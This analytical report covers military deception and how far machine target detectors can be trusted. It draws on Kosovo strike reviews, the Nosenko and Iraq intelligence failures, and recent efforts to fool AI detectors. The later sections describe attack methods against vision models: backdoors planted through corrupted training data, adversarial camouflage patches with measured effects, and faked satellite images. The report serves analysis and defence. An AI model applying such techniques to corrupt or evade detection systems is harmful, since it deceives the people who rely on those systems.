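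After the war, investigators could visit the strike sites, which is rare. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, published the results of a review in September 1999, and the Pentagon repeated its totals in a report to Congress on the campaign early in 2000. The reviewers compared each strike pilots had reported with cockpit video, other imagery, witness accounts and wreckage.

| Target | Strikes pilots reported | Strikes the review counted as successful | Share |
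|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 181 | 93 | 51% |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 317 | 153 | 48% |
| Artillery and mortars | 857 | 389 | 45% |
| Other military vehicles | 600 | 339 | 57% |
| All | 1,955 | 974 | 50% |

A detector that made these reports would have had a precision of about 50%. By NATO's own count, decoys account for only a small part of the shortfall, although photographs of wooden tanks made them famous. More often, several pilots had reported the same vehicle, or the reviewers could find nothing to confirm the strike.

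Even the review's count may be too high. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported that Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks, 18 armoured personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. The Pentagon stood by the larger numbers, arguing that the Yugoslav army had had time to remove damaged equipment, so the wrecks gave only a minimum. That is a fair point, but it is hard to know how much of the difference it explains. About half of the tank reports were right by the review's count, but fewer than one in twelve by the count of wrecks.

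That gap matters to anyone who wants to score a detector against what was actually there during a war. Investigators had visited these sites on foot within months, and the two counts of destroyed tanks still differ by a factor of more than six. Nobody will ever make such a visit to most of the places a detector covers.

The decoys may also have had effects that the table does not show. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985), a US Army major's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, models two opponents who each try to fire first. One of them sets up a dummy of himself. If the dummy looks more real than he does, his opponent shoots the dummy and loses. If the two look identical, the opponent has a 50% chance of picking the right one. The opponent can improve his odds by waiting until he is close enough to tell them apart, but waiting gives the other man time to shoot.

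With four identical dummies instead of one, the chance of picking the real target falls to one in five. NATO's pilots would have had to fly lower, within range of more guns and missiles, to tell a dummy from a tank. A decoy can therefore be useful even if no one bombs it, because finding out what it is takes fuel or time, or puts someone at risk.

### Expectations, and Whaley's 232 battles

The victims in most of these cases already believed something that made the deceiver's work easier. The British thought the ships would pass at night, and American officials thought India would hold back. The first of the ten rules in *Deception Maxims* is that reinforcing someone's existing belief is generally easier than changing it. The study calls this Magruder's Principle, after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched a small force about in front of a Union commander already inclined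 to think he was outnumbered.

The Allied plan for Normandy is the standard example. According to a US Army deception manual on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Allies knew from decoded German messages that Hitler expected the landing near Calais. They only had to reinforce that belief.

Arithmetic shows why this works even on careful people. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance of a nuclear test this month, then sees a picture that is five times as likely if a test is coming as if it is not. Her estimate should rise to about 9%, and she would be right to report that a test remains unlikely. If she had started at 30%, the same picture would take her to 68%. A deceiver who knows that she starts at 2% does not need to hide every sign.

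Van Vleet describes two wartime practitioners' reports on how to deceive, one by a planner at the Allied headquarters in Europe and the other by a German general, Hans von Greiffenberg. Both men wanted strict secrecy, central control and more than one source to confirm the lie. Oddly, neither advised playing to what the enemy already believed, though Van Vleet suspects that the planners did so anyway without giving it a name.

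*Deception Maxims* tested the principle on 232 engagements from a collection that the historian Barton Whaley had put together. Deception is known to have played a part in 131 of them:

| | Cases with known deception | Followed by surprise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception matched the victim's expectations | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Deception did not match them | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 131 | 123 | 94% |

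Deceptions that ran against expectations failed about five times as often as those that matched them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in forty, so the difference is probably real if the cases are sound. But it depends on only four failures in each group, and if two of the four in the smaller group had succeeded, chance could easily explain the remaining gap. The first column shows that planners matched their deceptions to expectations in 84% of the cases, which suggests that experienced deceivers follow the rule whether or not they write it down.

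The 94% figure is much less trustworthy. *Deception Maxims* cautioned readers about the sample and said only that the data "suggest the efficacy" of the principle. The later Army manual made the stronger claim that the history was enough "to confirm the truth" of the principle.

The caution was right, because of how battles got into the collection. Van Vleet, who reanalysed Whaley's data for his thesis, sorts them into three lists. Two contain cases of surprise or deception, one strategic and one tactical, and the third contains tactical battles with neither. A deception that achieved surprise could get onto the first two lists for either the surprise or the deception. One that failed could get there only if somebody had recorded the attempt, and failed deceptions leave few traces. If the enemy ignores a dummy camp and the battle goes ahead, a historian sees an ordinary attack.

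Whaley's cases contain about 15 successes for every failure. If half of all deceptions succeeded, a success would have to be about 15 times as likely as a failure to enter the collection. If 80% succeeded, it would have to be only about four times as likely. A factor of four seems easy to believe, and 15 seems high but not absurd, so the true success rate could be well below 94%.

Another problem with comparing the two rows is that whoever judged what the victim had expected knew how the battle turned out. In hindsight, a general who was surprised in the south looks as if he had expected the attack in the north, so some deceptions may have been put in the first row because they worked.

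In *Military Deception in Focus*, a recent reassessment, US Marine Corps officer Skeffington drew 40 historical battles at random and found that commanders used deception in 30% to 53% of military operations, against earlier estimates of more than 80%. Forty battles is a small sample, and his figure cannot correct the 94% estimate of how often deception succeeds, because it measures only how often commanders try it. But it does show how far off the earlier estimates of one quantity could be, which is a reason to doubt the other. A third to a half of operations is still a lot, but most reports from an operation that includes a trick may well be true, so his figure does not estimate how often a single report will be false.

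### Good reasons for wrong conclusions

Unlike an opaque detector, most of these interpreters could have explained why they reached their conclusion, and their reasons would have been good. The buildings at Chekhov did look like laboratories, there was smoke over Rabta, and the desert at Pokhran did look quiet. A sceptical superior could have checked each statement against the picture and found it accurate.

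This limits how much a detector's explanations can help. An explanation such as "it has the length of a launcher" supports the claim that the object looks like a launcher, and the deceiver built it to look like one. An accurate explanation would list the features he built, and an analyst who checked them would become more confident in the detection. Explanations should help more with accidental errors, such as the concrete pad that raises a launcher score, because nobody has arranged for those to look convincing.

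At Chekhov and Rabta the deception failed when someone looked for an effect that the real thing would have produced and the deceiver had not supplied. Analysts now do something close to this formally in the method of competing hypotheses, which requires a second explanation to test against the first. In both cases, the people who had a second explanation in mind had it because of their work or training. A detector that can only output "launcher" or "not launcher" cannot represent "something built to look like a launcher", so the analyst has to think of that possibility.

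With the Swingate plots, by contrast, the available evidence showed that the label was wrong. Igoe could overrule it because he received the plots with their speed. If a modern system had sent him only "rescue aircraft, 0.88", he could not have compared their speed with a ship's. This is one case, but it suggests that an agency with an opaque detector should pass on the raw measurements (speed, size, time, heat) along with the label, even if the model's reasons remain unavailable. The measurements are easy to send, and an analyst can use them without understanding the model.

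All five deceptions were discovered, but that is only weakly reassuring because a deception that still holds could not be included as an example. In Kosovo the truth came from people on the ground after the fighting had stopped, and in India it came from the deceiver himself. Questioning the interpreters harder would have been of limited use in either place.

Machines would have been immune to some of the pressures in these stories. No one can embarrass a detector by calling it a scaremonger, and it does not get used to noise as a tired operator does. But engineers often build something very like habituation into monitoring software by having it compare today's reading with a recent average, so that it adapts to the seasons. Suppose a program raises an alarm whenever radar noise reaches double the average of the previous 14 days. If the noise grows by a tenth each day, it never gets past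 about 1.9 times that average, so the alarm never sounds. A program that compared each day with a fixed level from before the jamming would raise the alarm on the eighth day. But it would also do so in every spell of bad weather, and after enough false alarms its users would probably want to go back to the moving average.

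## When has suspicion of deception itself misled analysts?

Suspicion of deception can mislead analysts when it falls on good information. In the 1960s, some CIA officers became so sure that the Soviet Union was deceiving them that they turned away genuine sources. In 2002, American analysts interpreted evidence that Iraq had no hidden weapons as evidence that it was hiding them well.

### The defector whom the CIA locked up

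Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, first offered information to the CIA in 1962 and defected to the United States early in 1964. Another KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had already warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, believed Golitsyn, as did David Murphy and Tennent Bagley, senior officers in the division that worked against the Soviet Union. The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years while its officers tried to make him confess, but he never did.

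In 1976 a team of CIA reviewers spent about six months on the case and concluded that Nosenko had been genuine from the beginning. They also examined how the suspicion had affected the agency. Intelligence officers normally judge a report by whether independent sources confirm it. But the theory known in the CIA as the "Monster Plot" held that the KGB might be directing any defector or agent as part of one grand design. Under that theory, officers could not assume any source was independent, and agreement between two sources could simply mean that the KGB had briefed both.

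Nosenko suggested that the CIA try to recruit two old friends of his, a Soviet official at the United Nations in New York and a diplomat in Paris. Both drank heavily and had marital problems, and the CIA had reliable information from other sources that they might be open to an approach. The division treated this corroboration as a reason for suspicion. A July 1964 memorandum noted that other sources had drawn attention to the man in New York, "supporting our suspicion that he is being offered to us." The division made some efforts to follow up both leads, but the reviewers could not tell how serious those efforts were.

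They had no time to search the many other files that might have shown the same pattern, so nobody has measured the full damage, but they explained why it could have been large. Almost all of the CIA's best Soviet sources between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, so treating volunteers as plants would discourage the agency's main supply of good sources. Angleton had alleged that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, was spreading disinformation. Other senior officers resisted the charge. If they had given way, the CIA would have discounted Penkovsky, whose documents described how the Soviet army hid its missiles.

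The believers in the plot trusted Golitsyn almost completely and doubted the others because of his warning. Colleagues could not easily examine their case, because Angleton never wrote a complete, documented account of the threat and gave out his evidence selectively, usually by word of mouth. After Angleton left, other officers analysed his staff's files and found nothing to support his central claims.

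Some people still think the suspicion was justified. The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* of a later account of the case says that serious questions remain, and Bagley stayed convinced that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect a spy inside American intelligence. The reviewers argued against Bagley's view that there was no known case of the Soviet Union infiltrating a major non-Communist government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a successful plant would not be known. Their better argument is that five specialists looked for evidence to support the original doubts and found nothing substantial. Even if the reviewers were wrong about Nosenko, a method that counts confirmation against a source would still have failed with genuine sources.

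### Iraq's missing weapons

In November 1990, before the Gulf War, American intelligence agencies had not detected a coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, and they judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that Iraq had hidden a large programme from them, had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium, and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. Iraq went on trying to deceive international inspectors.

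The agencies overcorrected. In October 2002 they told the Bush administration that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. They also judged that they were seeing only part of Iraq's effort because Baghdad was so good at denial and deception. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991, and no substantial stocks of biological or chemical weapons.

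The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, which Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led for the president, describes how suspicion of deception misled analysts. The commissioners thought it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had hidden weapons, given its record of using and concealing them. But the hypothesis gradually became a presumption, and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some took contradictory information as a sign of further concealment.

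The clearest example is Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Yet they had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a "cover story". The commissioners concluded that the analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove, because they treated even evidence against it as support.

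The same analysts believed an informant, codenamed Curveball, who supplied virtually all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants and had made it up. The commissioners found that CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the reports matched what they already believed. This fits what Daniel and colleagues concluded in their deception study, that people alerted to possible deception still tend to favour their first hypothesis. A general warning that the enemy is lying can make people doubt only the evidence they already disliked.

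A Senate committee had reached similar conclusions in July 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), it found that the agencies' judgments were overstated or unsupported, and that "groupthink" had left CIA analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes.

### What an empty picture can show

The agencies learned from the Gulf War that they could easily miss a weapons programme. This should have led them to treat finding nothing as weaker evidence that there were no weapons, but it gave them no reason to treat it as evidence that there were.

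Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden weapon at a site. If the weapon is there, a satellite picture will miss it 90% of the time. If it is not there, the picture will always show nothing. In 100 such cases, 50 sites have a weapon and 45 of those look empty, as do all 50 sites without one. So 45 of the 95 empty-looking sites have a weapon, and an empty picture lowers her estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

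In general, if *p* is her estimate before the picture and *m* is the chance that the picture misses a weapon that is there, her estimate afterwards should be

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If an analyst puts the chance of hidden weapons at 50% and thinks that the camera misses half of all hidden weapons, an empty picture should lower her estimate to 33%. If she then learns that the enemy is better at hiding than she had assumed, and that the camera misses 90%, she should raise her estimate to 47%. If she learns that it misses every weapon, she should return to 50%. No miss rate should take her above 50%, because better concealment only makes the empty picture less informative.

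Before an analyst looks at a satellite picture, her estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. Here she has a 5% chance of seeing a weapon, which would make her certain, and a 95% chance of seeing none, which would leave her at 47%. The average is 50%, the same as her estimate before looking. If seeing a weapon would raise her estimate, failing to see one has to lower it. An analyst who expects to become more suspicious whatever the picture shows has made a mistake before seeing it.

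How much repeated searches should count depends on why they might fail:

| Empty pictures so far | Chance of a weapon, if each picture has its own 10% chance of showing it | Chance of a weapon, if 90% of hiding places defeat every picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% |
| 20 | 11% | 47% |

In the middle column, the vehicle sometimes comes out of its shed, so twenty empty pictures nearly settle the matter. In the last column, the weapon is in a tunnel that no satellite can see into, so pictures after the first add no information. Someone who says that twenty empty pictures prove little may therefore be right, but his claim depends on there being a tunnel, and others can look for evidence of one.

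Seeing nothing can be a sign of hiding when an innocent site would have shown something. Suppose a working fertiliser plant has lorries outside it in 95% of pictures, and a plant with something to hide keeps them away 60% of the time. A picture without lorries is then twelve times as likely at the second plant, and the analyst should take it seriously. But she can only draw this conclusion because she knows what an innocent plant looks like. By the same reasoning, a picture with lorries should reassure her.

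The tubes raise a slightly different problem, because there the analysts had evidence and explained it away. Suppose an analyst starts out 70% sure the tubes are for centrifuges. He thinks there is a 90% chance they would exactly match the old rocket tubes if they were for rockets, and a 10% chance if they were for centrifuges. The match should lower his confidence that they are for centrifuges to 21%. Now suppose he decides that a government as cunning as Iraq's would always choose centrifuge tubes that matched, to have a cover story. The same match now raises his confidence to 72%.

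These invented numbers illustrate the error. Because deception could explain the match, the analyst assumed that a deceiver would certainly have arranged it. But if Iraq wanted centrifuges, it might have bought tubes better suited to them and lied about their purpose, or bought them secretly, or not thought of rockets. If the analyst believes that 30% of centrifuge buyers would have arranged an exact match, his estimate should fall to 44%. Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets should hardly change his estimate, since Iraq would have said so in either case.

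The method of competing hypotheses makes analysts do this comparison for each fact. Richards Heuer, who devised the method, had been involved in the Nosenko dispute. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared by 1975 that the position he had taken in it would block his promotion in operations. A neighbour who led an analytical office suggested he join its unit for developing methods of analysis. An analyst later used Heuer's method to show that the fire at Rabta was faked, so it can reveal real deception as well as correct a false suspicion of it.

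### Why organisations avoid finding deceptions

The Monster Plot also made the CIA worse at catching real deceptions. When the Reagan administration pressed the agency to study Soviet deception in the early 1980s, the officers who ran its spies resisted. Bruce attributes this to their "searing experience" under Angleton. They had spent years rebuilding operations damaged by the search for an imaginary deception, and now outsiders wanted them to look for deception again. Some managers also thought the new work pandered to conservatives in the White House and Congress.

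In 1984 the CIA brought together about 75 senior officials and experts to debate whether the Soviet Union had ever practised strategic deception against the United States, or could do so. Nobody disputed that it deceived on the battlefield. In his report to the director, Bruce sorted the participants into believers, non-believers and agnostics. The agnostics, most of them analysts, left understanding both sides better, but few people changed their minds.

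Bruce describes a second obstacle that would exist even without Angleton. Anyone who uncovers a successful deception also shows that colleagues fell for it. The analyst who exposed the staged fire at Rabta forced the CIA to correct reports it had already published, which made the finding controversial inside the agency. Managers therefore had little reason to support such work. The CIA had started its course on deception analysis in 1985, after the conference recommended one, and the Rabta analyst had taken it. The agency dropped the course about six years later, citing a lack of interest. When James Woolsey became director in 1993 and heard this, he compared it to a navy that did not teach its sailors to swim.

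Bruce spent much of his career arguing for more of this work, so he is not a neutral witness to why it declined. He also gives more ordinary reasons, including the collapse of the Soviet Union and the budget cuts that followed. Still, the incentive he describes is plausible, and it would affect a detector's owners too. In the launcher example, an analyst who exposes the 80 reported decoys cuts the detector's measured precision from 87% to 31%. Although the detector itself has not changed, the people who bought it and the commanders who acted on its reports would have to explain their decisions.

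An agency could reduce this problem by having people who did not make the original judgments look for deception, as the Air Force did with the group that exposed the Soviet bunkers. But a team whose only job is to find deception has a reason to see it where there is none, so someone outside the team needs to check its findings.

### Calling a report a spoof

Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that passes for a genuine one. An analyst who receives "launcher, 0.91" for a place where he was sure there were no launchers can always say that the enemy spoofed the detector, and there is nothing in the report that would prove him wrong. The president's advisers could not have dismissed the missiles in Cuba so easily, because Lundahl and Graybeal had given a length, and a sceptic would have had to explain why anybody would build 67-foot dummies. When the detector is opaque, there are no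 reasons to weigh for either the report or the accusation, so the analyst's prior opinion will usually decide the matter.

An analyst who accepts the detector reports he expected and calls the others spoofs will end up believing what he would have believed without the detector. He may also feel more confident, because he remembers the reports that agreed with him.

Justified doubt should usually have a smaller effect than this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the opponent has put out 100 decoys this month. He receives one report and does not know how many others the detector has made. On average he can expect 80 reports that month, 45 of them correct, so the chance that this one is right falls from 70% to 56%. If he were certain of the decoys, the chance would still be 31%. Even then, the report would make a site about seven times as likely to hold a launcher, because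 only about 5% of all the sites, decoys included, hold one.

An opponent may find it easier to destroy trust in a detector than to fool it, which would be a deception that only adds confusion. Suppose he puts out ten decoys instead of 100, and the detector reports eight of them. Its precision falls only from 70% to about 63%. He then lets a journalist photograph one of the fakes, and the embarrassed commanders stop acting on the detector's reports. The ten decoys have in effect hidden all 45 launchers that the detector was finding, whereas camouflaging 25 real launchers hid only 15 of them. This works only if the commanders overreact, and he can't be sure that they will. CIA officers took one defector's warning as a reason to doubt nearly everybody else, without the KGB having to do even this much.

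## How are targets deceiving machine detectors, and how well does it work?

How much a commander should distrust a detector depends partly on how easily an opponent can fool it. Armies have openly tried to fool detectors since at least 2023, when Russia began laying tyres on its bombers, but outsiders rarely learn what the other side's detectors reported. Accounts from the field therefore show which tricks soldiers think are worth trying, but not how often they work. Researchers have measured that only in controlled tests, where they could see every detector report. Those tests mostly used civilian cars, small drones and public software, and they cover few of the tricks that soldiers use.

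### Where a deceiver can interfere

A detector's report, such as "launcher, 0.91", depends on what was on the ground, the image that reached the model, and the examples the model learned from. An opponent can tamper with any of these.

On the ground, an enemy can hide a launcher, change how it looks or build a decoy. He does not need access to the other side's computers, because the camera will photograph whatever he has arranged. But he does not choose the camera's height or angle, so the deception has to work from wherever the other side takes the picture.

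A deceiver can alter or replace an image between the sensor and the model. This would let him change any pixel as he liked, but he would first have to break into a network. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, left this route out of its assessment, noting that an intruder who had got that far could also launch more destructive attacks. But a destructive attack would alert the network's owner to the break-in, so a deceiver may prefer to change one image quietly.

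The two routes overlap with radar because a ground transmitter can add false echoes while the sensor records the scene. Zhang and colleagues point out that these echoes could fool human interpreters as well as software.

Training examples are the hardest for an opponent to reach, but corrupting them can make a model err months later on images that nobody has altered.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

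A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked several times. The defence news site The War Zone thought the tyres were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare a camera image of the target with stored pictures than to act as makeshift armour, which was how some observers explained them. Ukraine had begun using such missiles, with infrared cameras, at about that time.

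In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, spoke about the tyres on Russian aircraft at a public discussion of AI. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), published by The War Zone, presented her remark as official confirmation of the site's theory.

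Her remarks support a narrower conclusion, because she was speaking about computer vision models in general and the outlet added the link to missile seekers. She gave no figures, did not name the models, and did not say whether anyone had run them on pictures of the Russian aircraft. So a senior official in a position to see test results vouched for the effect, but its size is unpublished. Tyres might confuse a detector and also stop a small drone, so an effect on software does not rule out the simpler explanation that they are there as physical protection.

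The effect is plausible. Rows of tyres break up a wing's plain surface and straight edges, and a model trained on thousands of bare aircraft has had no examples of such a wing. The change is also large enough for a distant camera to record.

Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. The War Zone cites no missile that struck a painted aircraft.

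Moore's main concern was how long an army takes to respond. If it needs six months to retrain a model that tyres on aircraft wings have defeated, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted soldiers near the front to be able to label new pictures themselves and send them back for retraining.

### Striped trucks

The same contest moved to the roads of occupied Ukraine in 2026, when Russian military trucks appeared in vivid zebra stripes. Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, using the American Hornet drone among others. The Hornet's software reportedly flags objects for an operator, who chooses which one to strike.

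RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, asked two specialists whether the paint would work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said patterns missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect it. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the stripes make a truck look unlike the data the model was trained on. Both reasoned from how such models work, and neither reported a test. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation programme, said Russia kept trying new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but declined to give specifics. The paint's effect on Ukrainian detectors is therefore a reasonable inference rather than a reported result.

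De Cubber also described a problem that makes military detectors easier to fool with paint. Engineers want a model that recognises military buses to ignore school buses, so they limit how far it generalises. This makes it more likely to miss a military truck painted in strange colours.

Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Somebody would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Pictures of a truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

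How much the Russians gain from repainting their trucks depends on how quickly they can do it compared with how quickly Ukraine can retrain its detector. Suppose repainting takes eight weeks and retraining takes two. The paint then works for two weeks in every eight, a quarter of the time. If retraining takes six months, the detector never catches up. This assumes that training on stripes does not help the detector recognise trucks painted with swirls. After a few rounds it may learn to rely on a truck's shape instead of its colour, and new paint would then help the Russians little.

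Zhang and colleagues were more optimistic than Moore about how quickly a detector can be updated. They wrote that once an army has discovered a trick, updating the model against that example is often trivial, and that a software update can go out in hours. Both views can be right if the computing is quick but gathering labelled images is slow. Ukraine's drones film Russian trucks every day, so it can probably collect the images it needs. An agency that photographs a rare missile launcher twice a year has far fewer images to train on.

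Brave1 says that a human always authorises a strike, and Humphreys thinks a person can easily see through the stripes. This human check protects better against false alarms than against missed targets. An operator can look at a wooden truck that the software flags and decline to strike, but an operator who relies on the flags may never look at a stretch of road where the software missed a striped truck.

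### Decoys and dummies in Ukraine

Russia's unarmed decoy drones are the best evidence from the war that a cheap fake can draw an expensive response. The Gerbera is made of foam and the Parodiya of wood, and each carries a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo. On radar they look enough like armed Shahed drones that defenders treat them as threats. In War on the Rocks in October 2026, Maurin, who served at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk and later founded a decoy company, cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

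This evidence concerns air defence as a whole, including the people who operate it. An officer who suspects that an echo is a decoy may still be right to fire, because if half of the drones are armed, one that gets through could destroy a power station. Decoys can therefore use up interceptors without deceiving anybody, and the accounts do not separate the software's mistakes from the officers' caution.

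Maurin wants armies to deceive the opponent's automated chain of sensors and classifiers as well as its commanders. His example involved only people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to speak from a trench that the Ukrainians feared they had lost. The Russians were listening, and two minutes later a Ukrainian drone saw two soldiers come out of a bunker to check the trench, which showed the Ukrainians who held it. The effect on automated classifiers, he writes, "is my proposal, not an observed result." He expects a false signature to work briefly, until the opponent retrains its classifiers on confirmed examples. He sells decoys and had reason to claim more, so the caveat is credible.

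Ground decoys can also cost far more than the drones that attack them. High-end inflatable armoured vehicles cost between $10,000 and $100,000, according to Maurin, while an attack drone that might hit one can cost about $400 before its explosive and special sensors. A decoy meant only to use up such drones would have to cost even less, and he knows of no documented use of throwaway emitters at that price. An expensive decoy can still be worth its price if it saves a real vehicle or opens a route for an attack.

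In 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned that an opponent with advanced algorithms would immediately discount a plain inflatable F-35. He wanted decoys that imitated the real aircraft's signals and daily activity as well as its appearance. Like Maurin's claim, this is an expert's judgement of what an algorithm would do, not a measurement.

There is even less evidence on smaller fakes. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026), a report for the Polish broadcaster TVP, describes mannequins in trenches that AI or a tired drone pilot could mistake for soldiers.

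Larger operations combine too many methods for anyone to isolate the effect of one. In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove and the heights around it, and its commander called deception a key factor. The corps says one of its units used fake signatures to create a false picture of the battlefield. The corps also struck Russian drone crews and jamming equipment, and it says its own jammers helped to disrupt or suppress about 20,000 drones, so the attack might have succeeded without the fakes.

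### Chinese preparations

China's armed forces write about fooling an opponent's AI as a task in its own right. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a concept published in May 2025 by the army's newspaper, PLA Daily. The concept targets the data an enemy's systems receive, the algorithms that process the data, and the computing power the algorithms need. Its methods include using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and flooding the enemy's computers with electronic noise to keep them occupied.

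The closest thing to a result on how well deception works is a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert. One side's artillery appeared to destroy the other's guns, but by the end the attackers had lost more than half of their own fire units. The defending commander explained that he had put out decoy guns and imitated his units' signals, and that these drew fire from the attackers' AI-assisted targeting system, which exposed the attackers' positions.

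That story about decoys is plausible but contains little about detectors. Defense One gives no count of how many decoys the software reported, how many real guns it found, or how often officers chose the targets themselves. A targeting system without AI might have done just as badly. The account also comes from the winning commander.

Chinese companies advertise camouflage against several kinds of sensor and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. These advertisements show that a market exists, but not how well the goods work. China evidently expects its opponents to use similar deception. Its drone pilots and air defence crews train to tell real targets from fake ones, and PLA Daily has warned commanders against depending on AI whose training data may be biased.

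### Faked satellite images

During the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, people on social media shared satellite images altered or generated with AI. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, traces one of them. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures of American radar equipment that it said Iran had destroyed in Qatar. Researchers found that somebody had altered a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain from the previous year. A row of cars stood in the same positions in the original and the fake. Millions of people saw the fake.

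Another fake image appeared to show that a decoy had worked, with American and Israeli aircraft bombing the painted outline of a plane while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. The image contained meaningless coordinates, and AFP found that it also carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI.

Neither image is known to have reached a military detector, and both were meant for the public. Still, they show how someone could deceive a detector through its data without a break-in. A detector given a fake satellite picture would probably report whatever objects appear in it, since it has no information about where the picture came from. Images an agency receives directly from its own satellites should be much safer than those it collects from the internet.

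An independent picture of the same place is a strong check on a suspect image. After an attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, images circulated that appeared to show the passenger terminal on fire. Vantor, a satellite imaging company, compared them with its own photographs and concluded that they were almost certainly AI-generated. An agency with satellites can make the same comparison, but a newspaper or a small country's army may have to wait for someone else to do it.

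### Corrupted training data

A Chinese military study from 2024 lists data pollution and backdoors among the ways to attack an opponent's AI. An attacker plants a backdoor by corrupting a model's training, so that the model behaves normally until a particular mark appears in an image and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Tests on ordinary images would show the usual precision because none of them contains the mark.

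IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research office, has a programme called TrojAI for finding such backdoors, but Defense One gives no example of a military detector that an enemy has corrupted in this way. An attacker would need to reach training data that armies guard. However, engineers often train a model on public images first and adapt it to military ones later, so some of the training data may be much easier to reach.

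An opponent could also corrupt the training data from the ground, as the disguise of the Soviet bunkers would have done. If the 80 reported decoys in the launcher example pass as real and engineers add them to the training set with the 45 real launchers, 64% of those examples will be fake. The next version of the model will learn to recognise the opponent's decoys as launchers, perhaps better than it recognises real ones.

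Moore's proposal to let soldiers near the front label new images would shorten how long a trick works, but soldiers in a hurry will sometimes label decoys as real. An agency that adopted the proposal would need someone to check at least a sample of the labels against other evidence, such as a second sensor or a visit to the site.

### Patterns computed to make a detector err

An adversarial pattern is a marking or image change computed to make a model err. Researchers use a model's own calculations to find a design that lowers the model's score for a target. To a person, the design may look like an odd sticker on a recognisable car. Most published designs have existed only on a screen. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns in a few fixed colours, closer to ordinary military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that they would hide anything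 in the field.

An attacker might be able to fool a model without having a copy of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simple program that sorted tiny pictures into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% on images altered by an attacker who had an exact copy of the program. Secrecy helped only a little, since accuracy still fell to 18% when the attacker had neither the program's design nor its training data and had to build a substitute. But the attacker in this test could change every pixel, which someone painting a real truck cannot do.

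To test the patterns outdoors, the same team used a drone to film a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove through dense foliage and open desert on a remote property. They used three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, and assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of all three. When they added the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patterns fixed to the Jeep could still confuse the detectors at low heights. At 100 feet, for example, the software detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them.

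Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report more success. They tested YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018 that they had adapted to find cars from above. On screen, the computed patterns cut its mean average precision, which combines how many targets a detector finds with how few false alarms it raises, from 56% to between 4% and 11%. Outdoors, they took images of a car from a building about 40 metres high and a drone at about 60 metres, with a paper sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof or strips around the car. The detector's average score for the car fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal value.

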